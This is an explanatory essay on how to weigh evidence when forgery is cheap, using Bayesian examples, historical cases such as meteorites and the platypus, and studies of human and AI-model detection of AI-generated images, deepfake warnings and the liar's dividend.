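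The same reasoning explains how weak support for a claim can count against it. Suppose a claimant sends nothing better than a blurred photograph that seems to show a dent. Only 5% of genuine claimants do this, because a clear picture takes a minute, but 40% of false claimants do. The blurred photograph then has a ratio of 1/8, and the insurer's belief in the claim falls from 90% to 53%.

*The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) analyses cases of this kind. It notes that psychologists had observed people becoming less convinced of a claim after seeing weak evidence for it, and had explained this as an error. But this may sometimes be a sensible response to the absence of stronger evidence that would have been easy to get.

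Comparing several speakers can expose one who reports selectively, because her reports will differ from the others', but this won't work if they all select in the same way. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* describes an imaginary city controlled by a Green party, where the facts favour the Greens and their Blue rivals equally often. Residents lose friends and promotions if they mention more than one Blue fact for every three Green ones. Thousands of people who never lie or coordinate could lead a visitor to think that the facts favour the Greens by three to one. Each resident reports a real observation, but the social pressure acts as a common source for all their reports.

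A visitor who knew about the pressure could correct for it, so admitted selection does less harm than hidden selection. But the rule people use to select evidence is often hard to work out. Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, has argued that nobody can always update perfectly on filtered evidence, even if a correct description of the speaker is among the possibilities they consider. In the worst case, knowing why someone said one thing would require knowing everything they will say later.

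Suppose one reporter reads out all the heads and then stops, while another reads out all the heads and then all the tails. After three heads, both have said the same thing. A listener who doesn't know how many heads there were can't tell whether a fourth head is coming or whether the speaker is about to start on the tails. She can avoid the problem by choosing the tosses herself. If she asks for the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses before anyone has seen the results, and the reporter answers truthfully, three heads give the full ratio of 8.

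## When does judging by prior belief lock that belief in?

A listener can protect herself from a selective reporter by choosing which coin tosses to hear about, but people who receive photographs and statements from strangers rarely have that choice. If they doubt the evidence, they fall back on what they already believed. This is often right, but it can lead to entrenchment, where new evidence can no longer correct a mistaken prior.

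People who reason perfectly well can still get locked into a belief if the only evidence available is too weak to change their minds. People can also get locked in by using a belief to decide which evidence is genuine and then mistakenly counting that evidence as fresh support for the belief. Better evidence would help the careful reasoners, but people who make this mistake can misuse good evidence too.

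### A spokesman who may always say no

Nora is 90% sure that a factory has contaminated a river, and Sam puts the probability at 10%. The factory's spokesman denies it. Both think there is a 50% chance that he would deny it whatever the truth, and a 50% chance that he is honest and would deny it only if the river were clean.

If the river is contaminated, the probability of a denial is 50%. If it is clean, the probability is 100%, because he would deny it whether he was honest or not. The denial therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 for contamination. Nora's odds fall from 9 to 4.5, so her belief falls from 90% to about 82%, and Sam's falls from 10% to about 5%.

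Further denials add no evidence, because the spokesman would repeat the denial whether he was honest or dishonest. The common-source ceiling applies here too, so a hundred denials favour a clean river by only 2 to 1, the same ratio as one denial.

Suppose the evidence comes from a water meter instead. Nora and Sam think there is a 50% chance that the meter is broken, in which case it shows "clean" or "contaminated" at random each day. If it works, it is always right.

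| Denials or "clean" readings in a row | Nora, after denials | Sam, after denials | Nora, after readings | Sam, after readings |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 82% | 5% | 75% | 4% |
| 3 | 82% | 5% | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 82% | 5% | 0.9% | 0.01% |

Repeated readings bring Nora's and Sam's views closer together here because a broken meter would show "clean" ten times in a row by chance only once in 1,024 tries. Repeated denials can't rule out a policy of denying everything in the same way, because that policy would produce a denial every time.

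If the river is clean, Nora is mistaken and the spokesman cannot correct her. His denials could bring her confidence in the contamination below 50% only if she thought there was less than one chance in nine that he would deny it whether or not it was real. Someone who was 99.9% sure of the contamination would have to put that chance below one in 999. So the more strongly someone holds a mistaken belief, the more trustworthy a source must seem to them before it can correct them.

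Neither has made an error. Both moved in the direction the denial supported, and both would respond to better evidence. A confession would convince them at once, since neither an honest spokesman nor one who denies everything would falsely confess.

Effortless forgery makes other evidence more like the spokesman's denials. Suppose the factory sends photographs of clear water, and Nora and Sam both think there was a 95% chance that it would send convincing ones whatever the state of the river. Nora's belief falls only to 89.5% and Sam's to 9.5%, however many photographs arrive.

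### Counting a belief as evidence for itself

Omar, who lives by the same river, is 80% sure it is contaminated. He sees ten photographs online, five of dead fish and five of healthy ones. An image generator made them all, and they would have looked the same whether or not the river was contaminated, so they are not evidence either way.

Omar believes the river is contaminated, so he decides that the pictures of healthy fish must be fakes and discards them. The pictures of dead fish look right to him, so he accepts them and gives each a ratio of 3. His odds rise from 4 to 4 × 3⁵, or 972, which takes his belief from 80% to 99.9%. A neighbour who started at 20% and made the opposite choices would end at 0.1%.

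The mistake is harder to see when some of the photographs are real. Suppose each one has a 50% chance of being genuine. Genuine photographs always show the true state of the river, and fakes show dead or healthy fish with equal probability. A photograph would then show dead fish 75% of the time if the river were contaminated and 25% if it were clean, so a photograph of dead fish has a ratio of 3. That ratio already accounts for the chance that the photograph is fake. A photograph of healthy fish has a ratio of 1/3. If Omar sees one of each, they cancel out and he should stay at 80%.

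He may still conclude that the picture of dead fish is more likely to be genuine. By Bayes' rule, if he considers each picture separately, he should give the picture of dead fish a 62% chance of being genuine and the picture of healthy fish a 29% chance. These figures are correct, but they already include his prior, so he must not feed them back into the calculation. If he starts again with 62% and 29% in place of the original 50%, he uses his prior twice. The ratio for dead fish rises from 3 to 4.2, and the ratio for healthy fish weakens from 1/3 to 1/1.8. His belief then rises from 80% to about 90%, although he has learned nothing about the river.

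Psychologists have long debated what is wrong with judging evidence by prior belief. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) discusses a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper on opinions about the death penalty. Lord and his colleagues accepted that people may reasonably judge a study by whether its result is plausible, but objected when people went on to "use evidence already processed in a biased manner to bolster the very theory" that had justified the bias.

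Jern and colleagues think this objection goes too far, because someone who reasons correctly can discount a surprising result and still end with a stronger belief. But that person must still assign some probability to the result being accurate. Someone who calls it spurious and then forgets about it will become overconfident.

They also point out that no correct calculation can make a person surer of a belief whatever happens. Their example is a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin gives red, black or green. If black would have raised his confidence, red should have lowered it. Omar could check for this by asking, before he opens a photograph, what it would have to show to make him less sure.

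### The dogmatism paradox

A philosophical puzzle seems to justify what Omar did. Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* traces it to an unpublished lecture by Saul Kripke. Suppose a voter has good reason to believe that a senator has never taken a bribe. It follows that any evidence of a bribe is misleading, since it points to something false. A person who wants to believe the truth should ignore misleading evidence. So the voter should ignore any such evidence without looking at it.

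Kelly recounts that a friend used this reasoning on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, begging him not to read a certain newspaper in case its fallacies changed his mind about free trade. The friend argued that Peirce already admitted free trade was the true doctrine and surely did not want to believe something false.

Gilbert Harman gave the standard solution in 1973. The voter may be justified in believing that the senator is honest before any evidence against him turns up. Once it turns up, she may no longer be justified, and then she has no grounds for calling the evidence misleading.

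Suppose the voter is 99% sure that the senator is honest, then sees a video that is 99 times as likely to appear if he is corrupt as if he is honest. Her odds that he is honest fall from 99:1 to 1:1, so she should now think it 50% likely. Even beforehand, she should not have been 99% sure that such a video would be misleading if it appeared, because her confidence in the senator came mostly from cases in which no video appears.

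Kelly adds that dogmatism makes belief depend on the order in which evidence arrives. Suppose two equally reliable experts disagree, and a dogmatist with no opinion yet consults both. He believes whichever expert he visits first and dismisses the other. Bayes' rule avoids this, because if one expert's testimony multiplies his odds by 3 and the other's by 1/3, his odds end up unchanged whichever he hears first.

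When convincing forgeries are easy to make, a dogmatist and a careful reasoner can be hard to tell apart. If convincing videos of bribery appear only 1.1 times as often for corrupt senators as for honest ones, a careful voter who is 99% sure a senator is honest will still be 98.9% sure after seeing one. Her reaction looks much like the dogmatist's. The difference would show if they saw a record obtained directly from the bank, because she would change her mind and he wouldn't.

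### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

Kripke's dogmatist ignores contrary evidence, but Kelly reports that people in the relevant experiments usually pay more attention to it than to evidence they agree with. He compares this to reading an argument for a conclusion one rejects. The reader suspects a flaw, so she searches harder and is more likely to find one if it exists. When two people who disagree study the same mixed evidence, each will find real flaws in the evidence for the other's side.

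When people look harder for flaws in evidence against their beliefs, those who disagree can end up further apart, a result known as belief polarization. McWilliams (2021), in *Evidentialism and belief polarization*, examines Kelly's conclusion that such beliefs may still be justified if justification depends only on the evidence a person has. The flaws people find are themselves new evidence. Limited time is another reason to look harder at surprising evidence, and *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) describes Kelly as defending the practice on practical grounds.

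Judging evidence by prior belief causes trouble when people add up the evidence afterwards. Suppose 40% of photographs are fake. Fakes are equally likely to support either side, and genuine photographs support the truth 90% of the time. A man who is 80% sure of a claim receives five photographs for it and five against. He inspects the five against it closely, finds two fakes and throws them out, but he only glances at the five that support it.

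He now has five photographs for the claim and three against. If he counts each as favouring its side by 3 to 1, his belief rises to 97%. But if his close inspection catches every fake, the three photographs against the claim must be genuine because they passed it, and each favours that side by 9 to 1. The five he barely looked at might be fakes, so each favours the claim by only about 2.8 to 1. Together, the three outweigh the five, and his belief should fall to about 51%.

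So the man was entitled to inspect one side's photographs more closely, as long as he gave more weight to the ones that passed. Instead, he gave both sides' photographs equal weight because he forgot that he had tested them differently.

### When trust and belief change together

In practice, people learn about a claim and its source at the same time, though in the examples so far they mostly had a fixed opinion about how reliable a kind of evidence was. In a simple model by Bovens and Hartmann, a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and reports at random. A listener starts with a probability for the claim and a probability that the source is reliable, and updates both using Bayes' rule.

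Suppose one person gives a claim an 80% prior and another gives it 20%. Both think there is a 50% chance that a source is reliable, and that an unreliable source would support the claim half the time. The source reports that the claim is true.

| | Person who starts at 80% | Person who starts at 20% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Belief in the claim after the report | 92% | 43% |
| Trust in the source after the report | 62% | 29% |

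Both become more confident of the claim, but the person who started at 80% now trusts the source more than before, while the other trusts it less. If the source later reports on an unrelated matter, the first person will take it more seriously. One report can therefore bring people closer to agreement on a claim while increasing their disagreement about the source.

People can also come to disagree more about the claim itself when two sources conflict. Suppose Ann gives a claim a 60% chance of being true and Ben gives it 40%. One newspaper supports the claim and another denies it. Ann thinks the supporting paper is 80% likely to be reliable and the other only 20%, while Ben thinks the reverse. For Ann, the supporting report multiplies the odds of the claim by 9 and the denial divides them by 1.5, so her odds rise sixfold and she goes from 60% to 90%. By the same calculation, Ben falls from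 40% to 10%.

Their beliefs changed only because they had different levels of trust in the newspapers, which they may have acquired long ago. Neither of them judged a newspaper by whether its report matched their own belief. If they had trusted both papers equally, the reports would have cancelled out and left them at 60% and 40%.

This model assumes that a source's reliability is unrelated to whether the claim is true, and that unreliable sources make random errors. A forger with a goal, like the spokesman, does not make random errors. Under the model, a long run of identical reports from one source must eventually convince everyone, because random errors would not keep agreeing.

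Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, suggest that people come to trust different sources by checking them against their own reasoning and experience. For example, someone might judge news reports about the climate partly by the weather she remembers. In the model, people know that their own reasoning is inaccurate but are certain that it has no political bias, though it may have a slight one.

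The model measures accuracy by correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two things vary together. A perfectly accurate source has a correlation of 1 with the truth. Bias is the correlation with a political position, apart from anything due to the truth. In the simplest version, people know how accurate their own reasoning is, and after many issues:

trust in a source = source's accuracy + (own bias × source's bias) / accuracy of own reasoning

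Suppose a reader's own reasoning has an accuracy of 0.1 and a bias of 0.1. A neutral newspaper has an accuracy of 0.8, and she correctly trusts it at 0.8. A slanted newspaper has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.7 in the same direction as hers. Her trust in the slanted paper is its accuracy plus the product of the two biases divided by her own accuracy, which is 0.2 + (0.7 × 0.1)/0.1, or 0.9. She therefore prefers it to the neutral paper, which is much more accurate. An unbiased reader would trust the slanted paper at 0.2.

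A small bias matters this much because her own reasoning is so inaccurate that even a perfect source would agree with it only slightly. When the slanted newspaper also agrees with it slightly, because the two share a bias, she concludes that the newspaper is very accurate. If her reasoning had an accuracy of 0.5 and the same small bias, she would trust the slanted paper at only 0.34.

Gentzkow and colleagues find that reading a wide range of sources may not help, since people judge all of them against the same prior beliefs. They also show that someone with nothing to judge sources against could never learn which ones to trust. So the model gives no reason to stop judging sources by prior belief, but it gives a reason to check those beliefs, for example on questions whose answers later become public.

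### Can shared evidence drive people apart?

If two people see the same evidence and agree on its likelihood ratio, they must update their beliefs in the same direction. Jern and colleagues show that people can move in opposite directions when something besides the claim affects the evidence and they hold different beliefs about that other factor.

They illustrate this with the death penalty. Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that it deters crime, but only a 20% chance that most experts think it does. Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that it deters crime, but an 80% chance that most experts think it does. So both expect most experts to be wrong. Alice and Bob also both assume that if the experts are right, a study's result is correct 90% of the time, but if the experts are wrong, their bias makes it correct only half the time.

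Two studies then contradict each other. This would happen 18% of the time if the experts were right and 50% of the time if they were wrong, so it suggests that they are wrong. Alice takes this as a sign that the death penalty deters crime, and Bob takes it as a sign that it doesn't. With these figures, Alice's belief in deterrence rises from 80% to about 88%, while Bob's falls from 20% to about 12%.

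They now disagree more than before, even though they agree about how the whole situation works and have not double counted any evidence. Jern and colleagues claim only that the results of the 1979 experiment could not rule out this kind of reasoning, not that the people in it reasoned this way.

We can distinguish Alice from Omar by asking what each expected in advance. Under the usual assumptions, a rational person's current belief equals the average of the beliefs she expects to hold later. If Alice had known beforehand that the studies would conflict, she should already have moved to 88%. Omar can predict that a mixed batch of worthless pictures will make him surer, but his belief doesn't change until he sees them.

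People can often predict their own polarization, for example when they plan to spend four years among like-minded friends. *Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian* argues that no standard Bayesian model can explain this. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst rejects the standard assumption that rational people always know how confident their evidence entitles them to be, rather than concluding, as most people would, that predictable polarization is irrational. If evidence is sometimes hard to read, a person might rationally expect to become more extreme. The test therefore catches double counting only when it is clear how strong the evidence is, as it is with Omar's pictures.

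Even endless evidence may not end a disagreement if people are unsure how to interpret it. An older result holds that two people who see an endless series of informative signals will eventually agree, provided neither has ruled out the truth. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, point out that this result relies on people being certain how the signals work.

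In a version of their example, two people watch a long series of signals, each of which is "a" or "b". The first expects 70% of the signals to be "a" if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. The second expects 80% and 20%. Both allow a tiny chance that the signals mean nothing. If the share of "a" settles at 70%, the first becomes almost certain that the claim is true. The second expected 80% or 20% if the signals meant anything, so she decides that they mean nothing and returns to her prior.

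If the two people's beliefs start at one-third and two-thirds, they will always end up at least one-third apart. Beforehand, each person is almost certain that they will learn the truth and that the other will not. The tiny doubt about the signals determines the outcome because nothing else can explain what the second person sees.

Such doubts are often sensible. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be damning, but if the inspectors found it everywhere in the country, they should suspect their instruments. The disagreement can disappear if people consider large departures from the expected share sufficiently improbable. Even so, *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* confirms that ideally rational people can move further apart despite endless shared evidence.

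### Ice, meteorites and the platypus

Sensible people have sometimes rejected true reports. The simplest case is Hume's Indian prince, who refused to believe in ice. Locke had told a similar story about a king of Siam, who trusted the Dutch ambassador until the ambassador said that water in Holland sometimes grew hard enough to bear an elephant. The king then accused him of lying.

The common-source ceiling could have kept the prince from believing in ice, however many travellers described it. If he thought there was one chance in a million that ice existed, and one in 1,000 that the foreigners were playing a joke on him together, their reports could not raise his belief above about 0.1%.

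Hume said that the prince "reasoned justly", but Millican notes that if people should reason like this, they might never accept reports of surprising new phenomena, and science could not advance. Hume addressed this problem in a footnote, where he said that the prince had never seen water in a Russian winter and so could not be sure what it would do there. The prince's extensive experience of warm water was nearly irrelevant to the claim, so he needed a less extreme prior. He could also have settled the question without testimony by travelling to Russia.

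Meteorites are a better documented case. In the eighteenth century, many scholars regarded the belief that stones fell from the sky as a peasant superstition. In 1768, villagers at Lucé in France reported seeing a stone fall. A committee of the French Academy of Sciences, which included the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, examined it and decided that lightning had probably struck an ordinary stone on the ground. In 1790, about 300 people vouched for a fall near Barbotan in south-west France, and the physicist Pierre Bertholon lamented that a town had put a folk tale into an official record.

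Reports from more villagers would not have helped much, because scholars could explain any number of them by saying that superstition spreads. A scholar who dismissed each report because stones cannot fall from the sky, and then cited all the dismissed reports as proof that they never do, would also have been double counting, because the dismissals would have reflected only his own prior.

Opinion began to shift before anyone settled the matter. The German physicist Ernst Chladni argued in 1794 that such stones came from space. In 1802 the English chemist Edward Howard showed that stones from several countries resembled one another and contained nickel, unlike ordinary rocks. Laplace suggested that volcanoes on the Moon might have thrown them out. His explanation was wrong, but it raised the prior by making falling stones seem less impossible.

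On 26 April 1803, about 3,000 stones fell near L'Aigle in Normandy, and the government sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. Biot questioned people of different occupations in many villages, including people far from the fall who had only heard the explosion. He mapped where the stones lay and found that they covered an oval about ten kilometres long, with the largest stones towards one end. He also established that nobody had seen such stones in the district before, and that local mines and foundries produced nothing like them.

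Biot's report persuaded most of the remaining doubters. Superstition could explain the villagers' stories, but not thousands of unfamiliar stones that lay in a regular pattern and had the same composition as stones from other countries. To doubt this evidence, a sceptic would have had to believe that someone had forged all of it, and even someone who thought meteorites very improbable could agree that such a forgery was even less likely.

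When the first platypus skins reached England from Australia at the end of the 1790s, naturalists suspected forgery. George Shaw, who published a description in 1799, wrote that the animal seemed at first sight to be "some deceptive preparation", with a duck's beak attached to a four-legged body. The suspicion was reasonable because the false-report rate for strange stuffed animals was high. Sailors were known to bring home "mermaids" that craftsmen in Asia had assembled from parts of monkeys and fish.

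Shaw looked for signs that someone had joined the beak to the skin and found none. More specimens followed, and the anatomist Everard Home dissected whole animals preserved in alcohol and published the results in 1802. Dissection was a good test because any real animal of this kind would have nerves, muscles and organs, and a craftsman who could sew a beak onto a skin would find it almost impossible to build those of an unknown animal.

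Another dispute about the platypus lasted much longer. Aboriginal Australians told settlers that it laid eggs, but many naturalists doubted this because they thought no mammal did. In 1884 the British zoologist William Caldwell shot a female that had laid one egg and still had another inside her. Investigators ended all of these disputes by finding something that the doubters' own explanation, whether superstition, forgery or error, could not easily account for. Better photographs or more eloquent letters would have done little to end them.

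### In defence of prior beliefs

These stories are a biased sample, since people remember the doubters who turned out to be wrong. The naturalists who suspected the platypus was a fake also rejected mermaid specimens, for the same reason. A naturalist who accepted every well-made specimen would have acquired many fakes.

Millican thinks that perhaps the main lesson of Hume's argument about miracles is the importance of base rates, meaning how common an event is to begin with. Ignoring them makes people easier to deceive. Suppose a claim has a prior of 1% and someone produces a forged video with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A viewer who keeps her prior moves to 1.5%. If she instead reset her prior to 50% to be open-minded, the same video would move her to 60%. A forger could then make her believe almost anything by choosing which claims to show her.

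Relying on familiar sources can be sensible for the same reason. Begby argues in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* that the habits behind echo chambers, where people hear mostly from those who agree with them, need not be irrational for the individual, even if they often harm the group. Someone who knows that strangers are trying to deceive her has good reason to rely on sources that have served her well, because they give her some protection against an organized campaign.

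That protection depends on how she came to trust them. If her sources correctly predicted things she later checked for herself, their record is evidence that they are reliable. But if she trusts them because they agree with her about the river, she can't also use their agreement as a reason to be sure about it.

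## How do people respond when fakes become common?

People who learn that photographs are easy to fake can inspect each one more carefully or trust all of them less. Researchers have measured both responses, mainly by asking people to sort real pictures from fake ones and by testing what they believe after a warning about fakes.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Psychologists separate these responses using signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements. Sensitivity is how well someone tells fakes from real items. The response criterion is how suspicious an item must look before that person calls it fake.

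Suppose every photograph looks fake to a viewer to some degree. Fakes look more fake on average, but some real photographs look more fake than some fakes. The viewer rejects any photograph that looks more fake than a certain cut-off. In the table, four imaginary viewers each judge 100 fakes and 100 real photographs.

| Viewer | Fakes rejected | Real photographs rejected | Correct judgements out of 200 |
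|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trusting | 50 | 16 | 134 |
| Even-handed | 69 | 31 | 138 |
| Suspicious | 84 | 50 | 134 |
| More sensitive | 84 | 16 | 168 |

The first three viewers are equally good at telling fakes from real photographs and differ only in their cut-offs. The suspicious viewer catches 34 more fakes than the trusting one but also rejects 34 more real photographs. The last viewer is better at telling the two apart, so she catches as many fakes as the suspicious viewer without rejecting those extra real photographs.

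Researchers calculate the two measures like this:

sensitivity = z(share of fakes rejected) − z(share of real items rejected)

criterion = −½ × [z(share of fakes rejected) + z(share of real items rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first three viewers have a sensitivity of 1, and the last has one of 2. A positive criterion means a viewer leans towards "real", and a negative one means she leans towards "fake".

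Suspicion also changes how strong a viewer's verdict is as evidence. When the trusting viewer accepts a photograph, the likelihood ratio in favour of its being real is 84/50, or about 1.7. When the suspicious viewer accepts one, the ratio is 50/16, or about 3.1. But her rejections are weaker evidence of forgery than the trusting viewer's, because she rejects so many real photographs.

### Judging pictures of damaged goods

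*Can You Trust What You See?* is the study in which untrained viewers judged pictures of receipts and damaged electronics. Its researchers collected 200 real photographs in ten categories, including dented cars, spoiled food and delivered parcels. An AI model described each photograph, and six image generators each made a picture from every description, making 1,200 fakes in total. The researchers didn't select the best fakes, although a forger would.

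The 136 participants each judged ten real and ten fake pictures. They knew that some might be AI-generated, and they could answer "real", "synthetic" or "unsure" but couldn't zoom in. Excluding the 5% of answers that were "unsure", they were right 64.8% of the time. They labelled 65.4% of the fakes and 35.8% of the real photographs synthetic, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.76 and a criterion close to zero, meaning that they leaned towards neither answer overall.

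Viewers rejected 38.0% of the real photographs of car damage and accepted 27.8% of the fakes. If every false claimant forged a picture, an honest claimant's photograph would be only about 2.2 times as likely to pass these viewers as a false claimant's.

Participants' success at spotting fakes depended far more on the generator than on the subject of the picture. They caught 93.0% of the fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, which is no better than guessing. Slower answers were less accurate, probably because people spent longest on the pictures they couldn't decide about. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72.0% of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6%. Close inspection could also mislead participants. Those who wrongly rejected real receipts often pointed to creases and warping, which are normal in receipts.

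The researchers also showed all 1,400 pictures to four general-purpose AI models. None of the models labeled a real photograph as fake, but they missed many fakes. GPT-5.1 caught 32% of the fakes and Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four, caught 58%. The four models caught an average of 5.9% of the fakes made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

This was largely a problem with their threshold for calling a picture fake. The researchers ranked the pictures by how fake they seemed, using each verdict and the model's stated confidence in it. In this ranking, Gemini 3 Flash placed a fake above a real photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the human participants. The model could tell the pictures apart better than people could, but it needed very strong signs to call one fake.

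Consulting all four models would not have helped much, because they tended to make the same mistakes. All four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, whereas four models with equal average accuracy but independent errors would all have missed about 10%. People's errors overlapped less with the models' errors, so combining the two would catch more, but people and models were still both wrong on the same 15.2% of the pictures.

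### Do other studies agree?

Later AI models make different kinds of errors. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 caught every AI-generated portrait but also rejected 22.7% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 68.2% of the real portraits, while Llama 4 Maverick accepted nearly all the real portraits but caught only 9.1% of the fakes made with ChatGPT-4o. An insurer that changed models could therefore go from accepting most forgeries to accusing most of its honest customers.

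The people in that study did much better than the viewers of damaged goods. They accepted 85.7% of the real portraits and caught 84.7% of the AI-generated ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.1, though sensitivity fell with age. But *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a review that identified nine studies of fake faces, reports that untrained people tended to perform near chance on high-quality fakes.

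These results needn't conflict, because accuracy depends heavily on which fakes the researchers choose. By 2021, experiments on early deepfakes had already found that people did better than chance on a collection of 166 videos, but no better than chance on 11 of them.

Training can improve sensitivity. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a session in which analysts studied 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones. Their sensitivity rose by 0.36. Their criterion moved slightly towards "AI", by an amount that chance could explain, even though the imbalance in the images might have taught them simply to say "AI" more often.

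### Warnings about fakes

General warnings seem to work differently from training. In 2020, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow showed 1,396 people a video of an invented politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine (*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, 2022). Half saw a real recording of the actor playing him, and half saw a deepfake. Above some of the videos, the researchers warned that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said, without saying that this particular video was fake.

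The warning made people more likely to call the deepfake a fake, by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, but it also made them more likely to call the real video a fake, by 0.73 points. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so the warning made people more suspicious without making them better at telling the two videos apart.

A second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Among 1,925 people who knew his party, the share who thought the clip was fake rose from 24.2% without the warning to 34.6% with it. The warning also cut by 14.1 percentage points the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

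Some added doubt is reasonable when viewers can't recognize fakes, but political deepfakes were still uncommon in 2020. Every participant saw the clip of Romney, so the experiment can't show whether warned viewers ignored it or wrongly treated it as evidence against what he said.

Campaigns against misinformation can have a similar side effect. In a 2022 experiment, about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw social media posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging the news, or news coverage of misinformation. Each type of post had two versions. Participants then rated the accuracy of several true and false statements.

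In the United States, five of the six versions reduced belief in the false statements. Four, including the one with no clear effect on the false statements, reduced belief in the true ones. The fact-checks lowered ratings of false statements by about 0.36 points on a four-point scale, while the four versions that reduced belief in true statements did so by 0.10 to 0.13 points. Only the fact-checks widened the gap between ratings of true and false statements, a rough counterpart of sensitivity. In Poland, news coverage that stressed the threat of misinformation narrowed the gap. None of the messages had a clear effect in Hong Kong.

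The smaller effect on true statements can still do more harm, because most people see far more true news than false. But the effects on Americans had disappeared a week later, so a single message is unlikely to leave anyone permanently cynical. The experiment didn't test what years of such messages would do.

### Videos that people know are fake

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found that a deepfake still influenced people who had been specifically warned about it, which we would not expect if people came to distrust everything. They made a video in which an invented official, John Carter, admits in a bar that he took a bribe. In their first experiment, 75 people watched it after reading that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Another 100 watched a version in which background noise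 hid the confession.

53% of those who saw the deepfake judged Carter guilty based on the video, compared with 12% of those who couldn't hear the confession. Among the 52 people who agreed that the video was fake, 54% still relied on it.

A second experiment, with 275 people, compared different warnings. The table gives the share of viewers in each group who judged Carter guilty because of the video.

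| Warning | Deepfake video | Real video |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| "Deepfakes exist" | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 47.1% | 65.8% |

Each of these groups had only about 40 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. The general warning reduced belief in Carter's guilt but did not make viewers more likely to call the video fake. The specific warning also made people doubt the real confession, even though the warning was false there. In a third experiment, about a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat, wrongly labelling the real video as fake had little effect.

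Relying on a suspected fake can be reasonable. Suppose a viewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the confession is fake, that a fake would leave Carter's probability of guilt at 50%, and that a genuine confession would prove his guilt. She should then put the probability that he is guilty at 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50%, or 60%. Many participants may have reasoned this way, since their average answer was close to "maybe yes". Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that some people may have treated the video as part of the story, because Carter was fictional. Neither explanation would justify a viewer who believed a real person's confession despite being certain it was fake.

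*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. The deepfake showed a woman accusing a local politician of a hit-and-run. A warning reduced its effect but didn't remove it. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the unflattering introduction together removed only about half of the effect the video had with the flattering introduction and no warning.

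Fake videos can also change feelings more than beliefs. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi made Americans think less of her but did not win support for the Capitol riot. The damage to her reputation had mostly faded by the end of the week. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found that fake scandal videos harmed politicians' reputations while text-only fakes did not, and that journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm.

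### The liar's dividend

When the public knows that recordings can be faked, someone caught on a genuine recording may benefit from calling it fake. This benefit is known as the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested for it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

Participants read or watched a real report of an embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each main party. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response, while others saw an invented statement in which the politician called the report false. In one version, the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and in the other, the politician blamed political opponents. The table shows how much each version raised support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

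| Politician's false claim | Written report, all four experiments | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stresses uncertainty | 0.17 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Blames opponents | 0.21 | no clear effect | 0.14 |

These are small to medium effects, but they could matter in a close election. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read a written report with no response from the politician said they wouldn't support the politician. The figure was 32% to 34% when the politician responded with either false claim.

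Lying about a video mostly failed, perhaps because people thought videos were hard to fake. The one success came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger and more people had heard of deepfakes. The denials were also worded differently. After a video, the politician alleged that somebody had made a deepfake, which may be harder to believe than a plain statement that a written story is untrue.

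We may learn less about fakes from the experiments than the name suggests. In the fifth, which used only written reports, politicians who claimed a report was misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologized. But they did not do clearly better than politicians who simply denied it, which they could have done long before fakes became common. Schiff and colleagues note that even simple denials might work better now than they used to, but their experiment couldn't test this.

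It is also unclear whether the lies work by changing beliefs. Three experiments found no clear effect on belief in the scandal. A later one asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, and 44% of people who saw no response believed it, compared with about 35% of those who saw the politician's false claim. A modest fall like this is roughly what Bayes' rule implies, because a politician's denial, like the factory spokesman's, is weak evidence of innocence.

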